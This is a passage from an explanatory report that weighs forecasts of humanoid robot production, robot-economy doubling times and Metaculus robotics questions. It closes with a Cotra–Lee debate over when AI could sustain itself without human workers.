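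The year spent building factories is the less plausible part of the 21 months. Denain and Rivière considered a jump in demand at the same time as in the scenario, but with ordinary managers and workers. They found it plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. In the scenario, annual production reaches 12 million robots two years earlier.

That would be a 60-fold increase in one year from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière expect at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, which would compound to a 61-fold increase over four years, so five times the wartime pace would be enough. But the figure of five is a guess, and the AI Futures Project says it is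 very uncertain about it.

The scenario's figure also includes robots of every kind. Factories already made more than a million drones a month in 2025, so the figure would be less remarkable if most of the robots were simple machines.

After that, the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could buy parts and materials from the human economy. To support this figure, the paper compares the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tonnes, while the factory itself probably weighs well under a million tonnes.

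That comparison makes doubling look easier than it is, because a car factory buys steel, glass and battery materials from suppliers that need equipment of their own. Binder's calculation includes those suppliers. It also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, but only after a first doubling that takes four to five years, a slow start that *AI 2027* does not have.

### Controlling existing robots or designing new ones

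In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence designs better robots, so the scenario doesn't depend on today's robots. Anyone who expects capable robots without a superintelligence's help has to assume that existing hardware is nearly good enough.

1X's head of AI made that assumption in 2024 and argued that any software that acts in the real world for long enough runs into the problems roboticists already have. An AI customer-service agent and a robot both have to cope with events they can't predict, recognise when they may be wrong and learn from a large, messy record of what they did. If the hardware is ready and robotics shares its hardest problems with software agents, the two should succeed at about the same time.

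Apple's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on a robot arm support part of this. But researchers can solve a shared problem in one field years before they solve it in another, and robotics lacks coding's huge stock of data and quick, automatic checks. Even if general AI and capable robots arrive together, both could come years after the automated coder.

Gajewski argues more narrowly that once a robot can reliably make individual dexterous movements, today's AI can already work out how to combine them into a complex job. The LADDER tests give some reason to doubt this, since specialist models that could usually make one movement failed at longer sequences of movements. A robot that assembled copies of itself would also need someone to make the motors and gearboxes.

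Clark has changed his mind about humanoids. In 2025 he thought they were unlikely to improve automation much in the short term, because the best warehouse robots used specialised hardware for a few carefully chosen tasks. But he wrote that "truly general intelligence would obviate some of the flaws", and that he would have to admit he was wrong if it arrived at the same time as two-legged robots. His newer forecast is for robots that work with tradespeople, who would be there to handle whatever the robots can't.

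UnHerd takes the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, where several robots ran faster than the human participants, as a sign of robots' durability. But running well is weak evidence that a robot could do most jobs. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds that summer, well under Usain Bolt's record, but that robots may still have great difficulty picking up a drink can.

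The newsletter Understanding AI expects humanoid robots to need many years, perhaps decades, to match human workers. One reason is that the best demonstrations involve jobs that take a person a few minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires the robot to remember what it has already done. General AI would probably solve that problem, but it would help less with other obstacles the newsletter lists, such as breakdowns, manufacturing costs and the safety of people nearby.

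The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). Hindustan Times also reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, which Brooks would dispute. But, like the sceptics, it identifies durability as a problem, since doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen.

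### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus has announced a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. Its robotics forecasts include dates for when robots will be able to build a personal computer and a small house without help. The computer question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, concerns small, precise movements with standard parts. Building the house would take a much wider range of skills and more strength.

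| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can robots on the market build a personal computer? | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house? | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| When will there be a reliable, general household robot? | August 2032 | 53 | October 2025 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 | December 2026 |
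| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 | December 2026 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese companies supply at the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 | December 2026 |

If the automated coder arrived at the end of 2027, robots would build computers less than three years later and houses less than five years later. The site's median for general AI is about 2031, so these forecasters apparently expect robots to do fairly complex work before general AI arrives. But very few people answered most of these questions, and different people may have answered each one. The household date also has a wide range, from April 2029 to June 2038.

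Forecasts for cheaper robots have risen quickly. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …* concerns a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Metaculus showed a 45% chance in October 2025 and a 74% chance in July 2026. More than 100 people had forecast by then, which makes this one of the better-supported figures.

The $500 billion question is the closest to one about large numbers of robots. At $50,000 each, $500 billion would buy 10 million robots, though a real project would have to spend part of the money on factories and suppliers.

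### From one robot to 100 million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate production once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough, for example from 1,000 a year with output doubling annually. At that rate, output would pass 100 million a year after 17 years, which is within Lee's time range.

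The wait is much shorter when starting from the roughly 54,000 humanoids expected in 2026. If output kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 100 million a year in a little over six years. If it doubled every year, that would take about eleven years.

Cotra and Lee therefore disagree largely about whether the trend has begun. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their AI is poor, so better software could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, particularly their hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying however good its AI is. He therefore doesn't count most of today's production as part of the trend.

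Lee's main example is Starship, whose box-shaped robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. After seeing them at George Mason University six years earlier, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still far from common. Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

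Starship's example is a good warning about machines that already work, but delivering lunch is not very valuable. A robot that could do most factory jobs would earn much more, so its owner could afford more repairs. AI that could repair robots would also remove some of the human labour that makes Starship's business expensive.

*Android Dreams* has a slower timeline than *AI 2027*, but its 14 years would still require very rapid growth in the number of robots. Denain and Rivière's estimates imply up to 8 million capable robots at the end of 2030. Starting from 8 million in 2031, the number would have to double about ten times, or once every 17 months, for robots to outnumber roughly nine billion people by 2045. *Android Dreams* also predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's economic output by 2045.

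### When AI would no longer need people

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. Their forecasts differ so much partly because they disagree about the last few tasks.

Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. For example, a robot bolted to the floor may be cheaper and more durable than a humanoid if someone brings it the parts. Lee doubts that a few thousand people could do all the remaining work, because it is spread around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building to connect a cable or fix a problem at a particular mine in Chile. He thinks that if AI ran the economy by directing human workers, it would need tens of millions of them.

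Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. Companies also have a strong reason to automate chip production, because AI developers want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can supply.

Lee questions whether AI would know enough to do it. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because much of the workers' knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on these jobs before the workers left, or that AI might learn quickly enough from textbooks and trial and error. Her second answer depends on AI becoming much better at learning on the job.

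Both forecasts cover more than robots. Cotra also allows for the possibility that a superintelligence invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make humanoids unnecessary. Her chance of AI sustaining itself through robots alone within ten years must therefore be lower than her overall figure. Lee's 50-year forecast allows for useful robots sooner. He thinks AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could cheaply do everything people do.

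Lee said he would move his dates earlier if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because companies could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Humanoid shipments have kept growing quickly since then, but factories are mostly running pilot projects. Large factory orders would be much stronger evidence against his view.
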